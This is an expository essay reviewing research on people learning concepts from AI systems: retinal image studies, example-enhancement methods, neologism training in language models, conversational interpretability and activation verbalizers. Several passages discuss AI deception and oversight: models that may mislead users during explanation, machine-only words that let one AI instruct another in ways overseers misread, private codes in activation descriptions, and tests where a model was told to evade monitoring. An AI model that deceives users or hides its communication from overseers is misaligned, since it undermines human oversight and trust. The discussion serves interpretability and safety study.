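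They trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. They then looked at maps of the regions that most influenced its answers, and at photographs that they had altered to look more male or more female to the network. These suggested that male eyes had more prominent blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Delavari and colleagues turned the two impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400:

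- In male eyes, the vessels had a greater total length.
- They had more branches.
- They had more nodes, the points that link the branches.
- They covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the side nearest the temple.
- The area around the optic disc was darker.

Delavari and colleagues then taught 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. Participants saw one male and one female retina side by side and had to pick the male one. They judged 100 pairs before the lesson and 100 after it, without feedback. The lesson took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation on the differences, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answers.

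| | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Someone who guesses on 100 pairs will usually score within about 5 points of 50%, so an average rise of 14 points across a group is very unlikely to be luck. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Scores may have dropped after practice because the practice pairs were clearer examples, or because people did better while someone was correcting them.

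After the lesson, the participants did roughly as well as the network that had inspired it. Delavari and colleagues report the network's performance as an area under the curve, which is the probability that it will rate a random male image as more male than a random female one. The participants took essentially the same test and scored about 66%, while the network scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. A strict comparison would need to test both on the same pairs.

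*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) lists a much better network, trained on nearly 1.8 million images, that reached 0.97. People who score 66% have therefore learned only a small part of what a network can extract from a retina. Ipek Oruç, who led the study, similarly says in VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that the remaining gap points to differences nobody has discovered yet.

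The design makes it hard to say that participants learned the network's concept. Every participant received both the descriptions and the practice, and the practice feedback used the patients' recorded sex, so 50 labelled pairs might have taught people something even without a network. A group that only practised would have shown how much the descriptions added.

Delavari and colleagues also tested their hypotheses on eyes, not on the network. Male retinas do have more branching vessels on average, but the researchers didn't check whether the network relies on this difference. It could be using something else that highlights the same regions on a map. Delavari and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the maps as inspiration for hypotheses, not as an account of how the network works.

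Every ophthalmologist also knew the words "vessel", "branch" and "dark" already. Participants learned a new connection between familiar concepts. Such connections can be valuable, particularly if the same method later helps find signs of disease, but people can learn them without acquiring any new concepts.

### Using a network to teach human categories

Networks can also help people learn categories that other people already know. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because such networks tend to respond to images more as people do. The network's score for the correct label predicted how often people would recognise an image, so a picture of a dog that gets a high "dog" score is usually easy for people to recognise too.

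The same score can be used to make a picture easier. For an image $x$, the method finds the change $\delta$ that most increases the score $L_{\text{correct}}$ for the right label relative to the average score for the wrong ones:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert < \epsilon}\Big[L_{\text{correct}}(x+\delta) - \operatorname{average}_{c\,\neq\,\text{correct}} L_c(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The altered pictures of one moth species had larger wing spots. In a separate test, people saw each animal picture for 17 milliseconds, and a simpler version of the method raised their accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Ordinary tools for adjusting light and contrast made no significant difference.

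In the main experiments, beginners learned to sort four species of moth, four types of skin lesion, or two types of colon tissue. They classified 128 pictures with feedback, then 40 new, unaltered pictures without it. The control group trained on random pictures. The L-WISE group started with the easiest tenth of the pictures, which were altered relatively strongly, then moved on to harder, less altered ones. Talbot and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately, with the pictures in order or shuffled. Most groups had about 30 people, and the control groups in this comparison had about 60. The table gives accuracy in the final test, where guessing would score 25%.

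| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, with the changes fading out | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Selected from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| The same selection, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE: altered, and selected from easy to hard | 60% | 47% |

L-WISE learners also finished training in about 11 minutes instead of 14. Talbot and colleagues report accuracy gains of 33% to 72%, but these figures compare how far each group scored above chance. For skin lesions, the 72% corresponds to 9 percentage points.

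The gradual increase in difficulty seems to explain less of the benefit than one might expect. Shuffling the easier pictures did no harm, and it significantly helped with moths. The full method didn't do significantly better than fading alterations alone or shuffled easy pictures alone. Much of the benefit apparently came from seeing clear examples.

This experiment has the control group that the retina study lacked, because everyone had the same amount of practice with the same kind of feedback. But the concepts, moth species and melanoma, came from biologists and doctors. The network only helped to choose and sharpen the examples.

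### Teachers who see things differently

A network may choose poor examples if its measure of similarity differs from the learner's. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect in a simple game with 480 people. Each participant saw a grid of blank cells or stick-figure dinosaurs, divided into hidden categories. A simulated teacher revealed the label of one item per category, and the participant guessed the other labels.

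Suppose a six-by-six grid has one category in each quarter. If the teacher reveals the label of the middle cell in each quarter, a student who gives every other cell the label of its nearest revealed neighbour will get them all right. But if the teacher has the same items in a different arrangement, the item most central to a category in that arrangement may lie in the corner of the category's quarter on the student's grid, beside the other categories. The student will then mislabel some cells in those other categories, even though every label the teacher gave was correct.

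Participants generally did better when the teacher's arrangement was closer to theirs. The pattern was less clear when the categories ran in columns. Across six levels of similarity, the correlation with accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs and 0.59 for the blank cells, and only the dinosaur result was statistically significant. Several participants filled in patterns other than columns, and Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people don't expect categories to form columns. A teacher with the right layout can therefore still fail if it misjudges how the learner will generalise.

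Sucholutsky and colleagues also argue that alignment can make up for a teacher's mistakes. In their analysis, an error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as a teacher with 40% errors and an alignment of 0.8. But no participant had a teacher who made mistakes. The researchers changed the answer key afterwards and rescored the original answers. With four categories, a student who had scored 90% would score about 55% against a key with 40% of its labels changed. Rescoring leaves out the damage that a wrong label does during learning, which could be severe when one example stands for a whole category.

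The result is still relevant to the choice between changing machines and teaching people. A system whose similarities match human ones, such as a vision model retrained with AligNet, might be better at choosing examples that people can learn from, but it couldn't suit everyone equally well. When Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated a teacher choosing one set of examples for a class of students with different arrangements, the students' average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew.

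People also have to apply what they learn from one system to another. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, studied models that make related predictions, such as a patient's risk of heart disease and of diabetes. If chest pain raises the first prediction four times as much as the second, someone who has learned only the heart model will give chest pain too much weight when predicting diabetes. Wang and colleagues explain the second model by how it differs from the first. For example, the weight for body mass stays the same, and the weight for chest pain is divided by four. Participants understood the second model best with this kind of explanation, though it took more mental effort than the alternatives. The study measured how well people understood the models, which doesn't depend on whether the models are correct.

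### What people copy along with the lesson

In Brinkmann and colleagues' mixed populations, 90% of the people who could choose a machine as their teacher did so. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine, and no human from the first generation had any influence left. This did no harm in the game because the machines' strategy was better on nearly all the networks. (The researchers had removed the 9% of networks where the short-sighted strategy scored higher.) But the players chose teachers by score, and they would presumably have copied a bad strategy just as readily if the score had rewarded it. If the rules had then changed, the players would have had no separate human tradition to fall back on.

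L-WISE could reduce variety in a different way. Strong alterations tended to make all the harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs. This highlights a real difference from melanoma, which is often irregular, but it hides how much harmless moles vary. The skin photographs also came mostly from people with pale skin. Talbot and colleagues warn that altered pictures might teach doctors what an average melanoma looks like on light skin. Melanoma tends to look different on darker skin, where doctors already diagnose it late. Their experiment couldn't have detected this problem because the test pictures came from the same collection, so a learner who had absorbed the bias would still have scored well.

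None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether the new skills last, or whether people who rely on machines, such as a doctor who uses one for years, get worse at working without them. Brinkmann and colleagues' participants finished in about 14 minutes, and the retina and moth studies tested people soon after training.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a longer record, since professionals have studied with programs for years. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that people's play has improved significantly since AlphaGo. They also cite a study of opening moves, where the changes were subtler and looked less alien when compared with the game's history. The second finding suggests that some of what players learned from the programs was a return to ideas people had already tried, or a variation on them.

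Both the historical record and the experiments show that people adopt what machines find when they can see that it works. In Go, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' game, they can see this quickly from the result. But AlphaGo arrived for everyone at about the same time, so there was no control group of professionals who hadn't been exposed to it. The programs that followed also let players practice against a strong opponent at any hour and get immediate feedback on every move, which could improve their play without any new concept.

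If a program judges the moves, measuring players' improvement raises the same difficulty as scoring the grandmasters against AlphaZero, and any mistake the players share with the program will go unnoticed. Even strong programs make mistakes. Researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, by getting it to misjudge a ring-shaped chain of stones that a competent amateur would handle correctly. People have since learned the trick and used it to win. They learned something a machine had discovered, but it was a flaw in another machine and is little help against a human opponent.

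Neither the Go record nor the experiments can show whether people learned a new concept or got better at using old ones. Suppose a professional begins to invade the corner early because programs do. The player may have memorised a sequence, or may have learned from thousands of practice games that a familiar invasion works sooner than teachers used to say. The player may also have a new way of judging what a corner is worth that would help in positions no program has shown them. Any of these would produce the same opening move and could improve the player's results.

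## Experiments with new words and dialogue

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles never got names for the ideas behind them. With names, they could have asked questions about the ideas, combined them with others and passed them on. Partly for these reasons, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had proposed coining words for concepts that people and machines don't share. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave the proposal its first detailed test in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They taught a language model new words, then asked it what the words meant.

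### Teaching a model a new word

A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds one embedding and leaves everything else in the model alone:

1. Freeze all the model's existing numbers.
2. Add a new word, say "plim", and start its embedding as a copy of an ordinary word that has nothing to do with the concept.
3. Collect questions, each with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. For brevity, these might be a one-sentence answer and the model's usual long one.
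4. Add "Give me a plim answer" to each question, and adjust the embedding of "plim" until the model favours the first kind of response.

The model never sees a definition, and it behaves exactly as before whenever "plim" is absent. If $e$ is the new embedding, $x$ the question with its request, and $y^{+}$ the response that shows the concept, the simplest objective is

$$\min_{e}\; -\sum \log p_e(y^{+}\mid x)$$

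This makes the wanted responses as probable as possible. Hewitt and colleagues got better results from an objective that also uses the unwanted response, $y^{-}$. One part rewards a higher ratio of $p(y^{+})$ to $p(y^{-})$, and another rewards a higher $p(y^{+})$. The ratio alone can rise even when the wanted response becomes less probable. For example, if training cut $p(y^{+})$ from 1% to 0.5% and $p(y^{-})$ from 10% to 0.1%, the ratio would rise from 0.1 to 5, but the model would give the wanted response half as often.

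Hewitt and colleagues tried seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. For each concept, a stronger model wrote three suitable responses to each of 700 questions, which gave 2,100 training examples. The researchers then tested the new word on 100 other questions and calculated

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training responses} - \text{usual score}}$$

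Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training responses for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, reducing answers to about two sentences. The table gives the results for all seven concepts. Its last three columns show how well Gemma responded to descriptions of each word in ordinary English.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
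|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** | **39%** |

Only the word for long answers did badly. With it, Gemma wrote about 1,040 words, compared with its usual 780 and the 1,510 in the training responses.

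The method also worked for five narrower concepts, such as language related to islands. Answers were scored from 0 to 2 for showing the concept, reading fluently and following the instruction. Scores ranged from 1.54 to 1.91 with the new words and from 1.72 to 1.92 with plain English descriptions of the same concepts.

A single embedding can therefore carry a concept about as well as a description can. But English could already express these concepts, and the stronger model needed English instructions to write the training responses. These experiments moved human concepts into a machine, which may not have needed new words for them. Some models don't need the training either. With ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead, Gemini-2.5-Pro did quite well, though Gemma did far worse than it had with a trained word.

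### Asking the model what the word means

More surprisingly, after training only on examples, Gemma could often describe a new word to people in English. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization.

They collected short and long descriptions. For the short ones, they asked Gemma for synonyms. For the long ones, they asked Gemma twelve questions, such as what "plim" responses are like, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the replies into a single instruction.

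A model can make up a plausible description, so Hewitt and colleagues checked each one with a plug-in test. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. The long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the first synonyms. One of those synonyms, "statement", closed 86% of the gap for one-sentence answers, and without it the average for first synonyms drops to 15%.

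Gemma's synonyms seem to describe each embedding's starting word at least as much as what training added to it. The researchers started the embedding for the short-answer word as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's list for it included "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its list included "solitary", "lone" and "single".

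A description can pass the plug-in test and still be incomplete, because the test checks only one measured effect of the concept. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, which means that a judging model rated the resulting answers about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with an average of 7.6 for the training responses. Its instructions to Gemma included replying with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but the description would give little help to someone who wanted another kind of wrong answer, such as a confident reply with the wrong date.

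It is also unclear how much of the long descriptions came from Gemma's account of the words. The new word was in the questionnaire, so Gemma could show the behaviour in its replies as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for "like", Gemini simply based its description on how often that word appeared in the replies.

### A word that means brevity only to machines

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word trained on one-sentence answers, the list included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the synonym had looked like a mistake. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat." The same request also cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model that had never encountered the new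 word, from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems to people unrelated to the word it replaces but has the same effect on a model. The best evidence is that the effect transfers to Gemini, which shows that it doesn't depend on the trained embedding. The strangeness of the word alone doesn't explain the effect either, since asking for a "record" answer left the length unchanged. However, both models come from Google, so something shared in their training might be responsible.

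The concept in this case, brevity, is an ordinary human one, and only its link to "lack" is foreign to people. The researchers judged the link to be foreign themselves, and they don't report asking people what a "lack answer" might be. Some people might well guess a short one.

Machine-only synonyms still matter for oversight because overseers can misunderstand text even when it is in plain English. If one AI system wrote "give a lack answer" in its instructions to another, a person reading them would recognise every word but probably misunderstand the request.

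### Three words at once

Another experiment came closer to a concept that people lack. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together. The first meant short, the second meant containing more numbers, and the third, "likely", meant that a stronger Gemini model assigned the answer a higher probability than a reference answer. The answer's log-probability had to be at least 0.03 higher per byte, which is roughly per letter. For two answers of 1,000 letters, that adds up to a difference of at least 30, which makes the likely answer at least $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, times as probable.

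People can define this sense of "likely" exactly, but they would struggle to recognise it by reading. The new word conveyed it to Gemma much better than examples did. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers were likely in this sense, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. For short answers, examples worked better (92%, against 74% with the new word).

Combining the words was harder. When the researchers asked for all three properties, the new words raised the share of likely answers from 24% to 67% but cut the share with enough numbers from 87% to 47%. Hewitt and colleagues report an overall score, the harmonic mean of the three separate success rates, of 0.48 for the new words and 0.39 for examples. With the new words, the share of answers that had all three properties can't have been above 39%, because only 39% were short.

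Gemma may have learned part of the meaning of "likely" from short answers that happened to be likely. But it didn't just learn to be short, because only 4% of its answers were short when the researchers asked for likely answers with numbers.

In the paper's main experiments, every learner was a language model. Gemma learned the new words and responded to the descriptions in the plug-in test. A natural next step would be to test whether people given a description of "likely" can pick the more probable of two unfamiliar answers. So far, the results show that new words can help people control a model, but not that they can teach people a machine's concept.

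### Teaching through conversation

A fixed description can't adjust to its reader. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should teach people how the models work through conversation. They define agentic interpretability as a conversation over many turns in which the model infers what the user knows and uses this to help the user understand the model better. The model also offers explanations that the user hasn't asked for.

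A model's picture of the user can be as simple as a remembered remark, for example that the user has never studied gravitational waves. It could also be an organised record of what the user understands and what confuses them. Without any such picture, the model has to guess how much to explain, and may bury the useful part in material the user already knows.

Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program that can hold a conversation. It discovers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", and designs puzzles that are just within the player's reach. The player can also ask questions. This would remove a limitation of the AlphaZero study, where participants got a fixed set of puzzles and couldn't find out how AlphaZero would answer their own moves. But all the examples in the paper are hypothetical, and it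 reports no experiment. Testing such a method would also be difficult, because the learner's replies help determine what the model teaches.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on the model's cooperation. A conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead the user, so for high-stakes safety work they recommend inspecting the network directly. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, which they saw as a chance for people to catch up. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra have since cast some doubt on that assumption, although most of the troubling results came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring.

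A further difficulty is that training a model to keep an accurate picture of its user improves its ability to deceive as well as to teach. A good teacher needs to know what a student believes and what the student will fail to notice. The human simulator in the earlier vault example, the reporter that says whatever a person would believe, needs the same information.

Kim and colleagues propose a partial remedy called "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while switching off or amplifying parts of its network, and ask it to explain what had changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers could see. This could catch some lies, but only if the researchers understood the parts they were changing well enough to recognise a false explanation.

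### Working out a concept together

Kim and colleagues describe conversations in which one side already has the concept, but often neither side has a settled one. For example, someone who sorts restaurant reviews under "service" and "environment" may not have decided where friendly staff belong until they read a review that mentions them.

Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, built Mocha, a tool in which a person labels some sentences and a model finds rules that fit the labels. A second model then writes counterexamples, which are sentences that match a rule but seem to need a different label. Suppose a person labels "Breakfast was delicious" as a comment on the product, and the model learns to apply that label to anything "delicious" or "good". Mocha might then offer "Breakfast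 was good but overpriced", which fits the rule but is mainly about price. The person labels the counterexample and the model revises its rules.

In a lab study, 18 people each used three versions of the tool, spending 25 minutes on each version. They labelled either reviews of restaurants and shops or passages from tales that expressed different emotions. One participant noticed that the model had learned to label a passage "fearful" if it contained the word "sister", a shortcut like the wolf detector's reliance on snow. The participant labelled counterexamples that mentioned a sister but expressed no fear, and the model eventually switched to more sensible rules, including one based on words like "frighten".

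Adding the labelled counterexamples improved the model's F1 score for 16 of the 18 participants, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.72. (F1 is high only when a model applies a label correctly and finds most of the cases the label fits.) Some of this improvement probably came from having more labelled sentences, because the comparison model was trained only on the original sentences.

The models also adapted to individuals. On the emotion passages, participants agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.41), while each person's final model agreed with that person much more closely (0.87). Mocha could therefore learn what each person meant by "fearful" without people first agreeing on one concept of it.

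The evidence about what people learned is weaker. Participants said they learned the most about the data from the version that highlighted how each counterexample differed from the original sentence. Some changed their definitions as they worked, and one decided that "service" should cover comments about staff. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected ratings and interviews, and the only improvement they tested for was faster labelling. The concepts participants refined were also their own, and they learned something about the model's rules mainly so that they could correct them.

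In this design, a model can also influence its user without anyone noticing. One participant saw that a sentence suggested as "sad" also matched the model's rule for "fearful", and gave it both labels. That may have been a good decision. But the researchers scored each model against its user's final labels, so a model's score would go up whenever its user adopted one of its rules. The hospital course had the same problem, since rising agreement could mean that nurses had learned something or that their priorities had shifted.

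Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) propose a broader structure for such exchanges in *Rationalize*. They ask both the person and the AI system to state eight elements of reasoning drawn from work on critical thinking, including purpose, evidence, concepts and assumptions. The two sides take paired roles that change with the task. For example, the system acts as a guide when a person explores unfamiliar data, and as an advocate that presents evidence and alternatives when a person must decide. The other pairs are investigator and informant, and teacher and student, where either side can be the teacher.

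The most practical suggestion is to let users correct the system's concepts and assumptions instead of giving a thumbs down. A user could say "your concept of X is too broad", or that the system has wrongly assumed two things to be independent. With the wolf detector, a ranger could object to the concept and not just to one photograph. Dasgupta and colleagues have not yet tested their framework on users. The framework also depends on the system accurately reporting the concepts and assumptions it uses. Otherwise a correction can backfire, as the ranger's did when the score for "long legs" actually carried information about snow.

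### How much of a model fits into words

New words and conversations can convey only what a model is able to express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimated how much that is in Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in a model's activations for every word in its vocabulary. It calculates how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, now and later in the text, and averages the effect over 1,000 passages:

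$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Applying $J_\ell$ to the activations, followed by the model's usual step for choosing words, gives every word a score. The average picks out what the model is generally ready to talk about, not just the word it is about to produce. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a question asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears on the lens's list although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

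Only about 25 of these word directions are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a large effect on what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they tried to replace its choice with another. They split the model's full representation of the new item into a part that the word directions could express, typically 6% to 7% of its variation, and the remainder, then scaled both parts to the same strength. Swapping in the expressible part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

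Variation measures how much activations differ, not how much knowledge they contain, so it doesn't follow that 90% of what a model knows is beyond words. Much of the variation outside the expressible part seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. Information can also move into the expressible part when a task requires it. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared on the lens's list. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude gave the answer, so it could put the length into words but hadn't been using it in that form while writing.

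When the researchers suppressed the most active word directions in Claude, it could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. A machine's most practised skills may run mostly outside the part it can report, much as a strong chess player may see a good move before being able to justify it. If so, someone trying to learn from a model by asking how it does something could get a fact it can state without learning how it normally uses that fact.

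A more basic limit for anyone looking for machine-only concepts is that the lens lists only single entries from the model's vocabulary, nearly all of which come from human language. A concept that people have never named might, at best, show up as several loosely related words. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found lists they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether these were noise, ideas that need more than one word, or real content they had failed to recognise.

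### Turning activations into sentences

Other methods produce phrases or whole sentences. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens approach to concepts that take more than one vocabulary entry, and tests whether the resulting phrase names the intermediate idea needed to complete a sentence. Researchers have also trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations.

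*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which use two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Researchers don't have to supply the right description, so in principle the method could describe something they hadn't thought to look for.

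A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description, because the two models could rebuild activations perfectly with a private code in which "lack" meant brevity and "small" meant a wrong answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an early system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers categorised the same activations better than the system did.

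The code doesn't seem to be entirely private. Another study discussed in the same paper found that a reconstructor built for one model could use descriptions written for another, although roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from training was lost. But those descriptions mostly summarised the text the model had been reading, and they relied heavily on quotations that weren't in that text. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, the rate of such false claims doesn't fall as training continues.

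People who read these descriptions need a way to tell which parts to believe. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) trained models to carry a secret word that never appeared in their output, then asked four activation oracles to recover it. The oracles' numerical ratings of their own confidence were useless. Asking the same question twenty times and checking how often the answers agreed worked much better. The most accurate approach was to give the oracle a list of possible words and have it score each one. That suits an auditor who already suspects a particular concept, but it can't find one that nobody thought to list.

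*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce errors by separating the description from its use. One model writes out the content of an activation, and another answers questions from that text alone, so it can't use the activation or the original passage to fill in anything important that the description omits. Most such systems can describe only one model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter for each new model so that a single shared decoder can describe several model families, and its results are competitive with those of models that describe themselves. A shared decoder would give people one set of terms for many systems, but it could also impose the same familiar phrases on models that work differently.

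In these reconstruction and question-answering tests, another machine reads the description. Machines are quick and cheap to test, but they are poor substitutes for people because a model may understand "lack" in a way that a person doesn't. A description could let a network rebuild an activation almost exactly without helping a person predict what the model will do next.

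## How to evaluate alignment in both directions

A trial of bidirectional alignment needs to test the machine, the people learning from it, and how well they work together. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, a nurse might learn to predict the output of a hospital's system perfectly and still not know when it is wrong.

### Testing whether the machine has the concept

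Suppose engineers retrain the wolf detector and test it on 100 new photographs. Of the 50 wolves, 45 are on snow, and of the 50 huskies, 45 are on grass. A detector that still responds only to snow will score 90%. The same detector will score 50% if each background has equal numbers of wolves and huskies. The test therefore needs many cases where the human concept and the likely shortcut lead to different labels.

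To find out which vision model is most like people, Avitan and Golan similarly recommend choosing images on which the models disagree. In their simulations with randomly chosen images, 100,000 judgements identified the right model less than half the time.

Testing a detector on rare cases also requires large samples. If it makes no mistakes on $n$ randomly chosen cases of a rare kind, its true error rate on that kind could still be as high as about $3/n$, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This limit is about 10% for 30 cases, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

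Correct answers don't show that the machine used the concept to reach them, so engineers should also intervene. They could replace the snow behind a husky with grass, or push the network's activations along its concept vector for "wolf". If the concept drives the detector's behaviour, strengthening it should make the detector more likely to report "wolf", and weakening it should do the opposite. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions should have much less effect. The vector may represent snow as well as wolves, so engineers should repeat the test with a vector built from images of wolves on many backgrounds.

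### Testing whether people have learned a concept

A larger version of the AlphaZero study could randomly assign strong chess players to two groups. One group would study positions that share a concept, with AlphaZero's continuations. The control group would study the same number of randomly chosen AlphaZero positions, also with continuations. Both groups would absorb AlphaZero's general style, so a difference between them would be better evidence that players had learned the concept. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) recommends measuring how much explanations written by people help others with the same task and using that as a baseline, so a third group could learn from a human coach.

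Half the players in each group would solve puzzle set A before the lessons and set B afterwards, and the other half would do the reverse, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets would cancel out.

The correct answers in a test also need to vary. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, found a test that lacked this variation in a study of medical students by Cabitza and Vicente. Students who had practised with an AI system and received feedback on every case later scored 55.8% on 30 cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic sign, against 48.0% and 46.2% for two groups that had received AI advice without feedback. But the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so students could improve just by saying "positive" more often. On 40 cases that depended on known signs, the feedback group did worse than the others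 (74.2%, against 78.3% and 80.1%), and all three groups scored about the same overall. A chess test in which every solution was a quiet move would likewise reward players who had learned only to look for quiet moves, so some puzzles should have an obvious capture as the answer.

People also have to apply the concept to new cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) describes a training pilot with four rounds of exams, which used 200 fixed cases to measure retention and 100 random cases to measure transfer. Doctors may remember individual cases from a fixed set, so performance on the random cases is better evidence that they learned something general.

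The final test should be done without the machine, preferably much later. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) measures success by how well people judge new claims on unpractised topics, months afterwards and without help. Immediate, assisted performance can be a poor guide to this. In a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised mathematics with a GPT-based tutor scored 36 percentage points higher during practice than a control group. On an exam minutes later without the tutor, the difference was −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 3.3 in the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues.

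The control group has to take the delayed test too. Suppose players who studied the concept score 46% right after the lessons and 43% two months later, while the control group goes from 33% to 38%. The gap has shrunk by 8 points, from 13 to 5, but only 3 of those points come from forgetting, and the other 5 come from the control group's improvement.

### Separating understanding from deference

Someone who has learned a machine's concept should be able to predict how the machine will apply it to new cases. Barbiero and colleagues express this as a requirement that two routes lead to the same answer:

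$$\tau_Y(M(x)) = h(\tau_X(x))$$

On the left, the machine $M$ processes a case $x$, and $\tau_Y$ translates its output into the person's terms. On the right, $\tau_X$ translates the case first, and $h$ is the person's prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of test forward simulation. They also suggest counterfactual simulation, in which people say what change to a case would make the machine give a different answer. Memorising examples helps less with this second test.

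A person can predict a machine's judgments without agreeing with them. In their paper on agentic interpretability, Kim and colleagues imagine a model teaching someone that it prefers responses in flowery language. The person could then predict which responses the model would rate highly while still thinking them badly written. Evaluators should therefore ask people what the machine will answer and, separately, what the right answer is.

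The second question is most informative when the machine is wrong. Suppose a test has 100 puzzles, and the machine gets 80 of them right:

| Learner | Correct where the machine is right (of 80) | Correct where it is wrong (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lessons | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Afterwards, copying the machine | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Afterwards, understanding the concept and its limits | 72 | 16 | 88 |

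The learner who copies the machine has gained 10 points overall but can no longer spot any of its mistakes. If the test had included only puzzles that the machine solved, this learner would have looked better than the one who understood.

Another medical study, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also discuss, found a real case of this. Some of its 86 students received advice from a simulated AI system that was accurate on most cases but consistently wrong on one type. Later, without the system, these students made errors on 26% of cases of that type, compared with 1% for a control group that had never used it. On the other cases, their error rate was near 0%, compared with 2% for the control group. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports the same kind of lasting error in three experiments, including on new examples.

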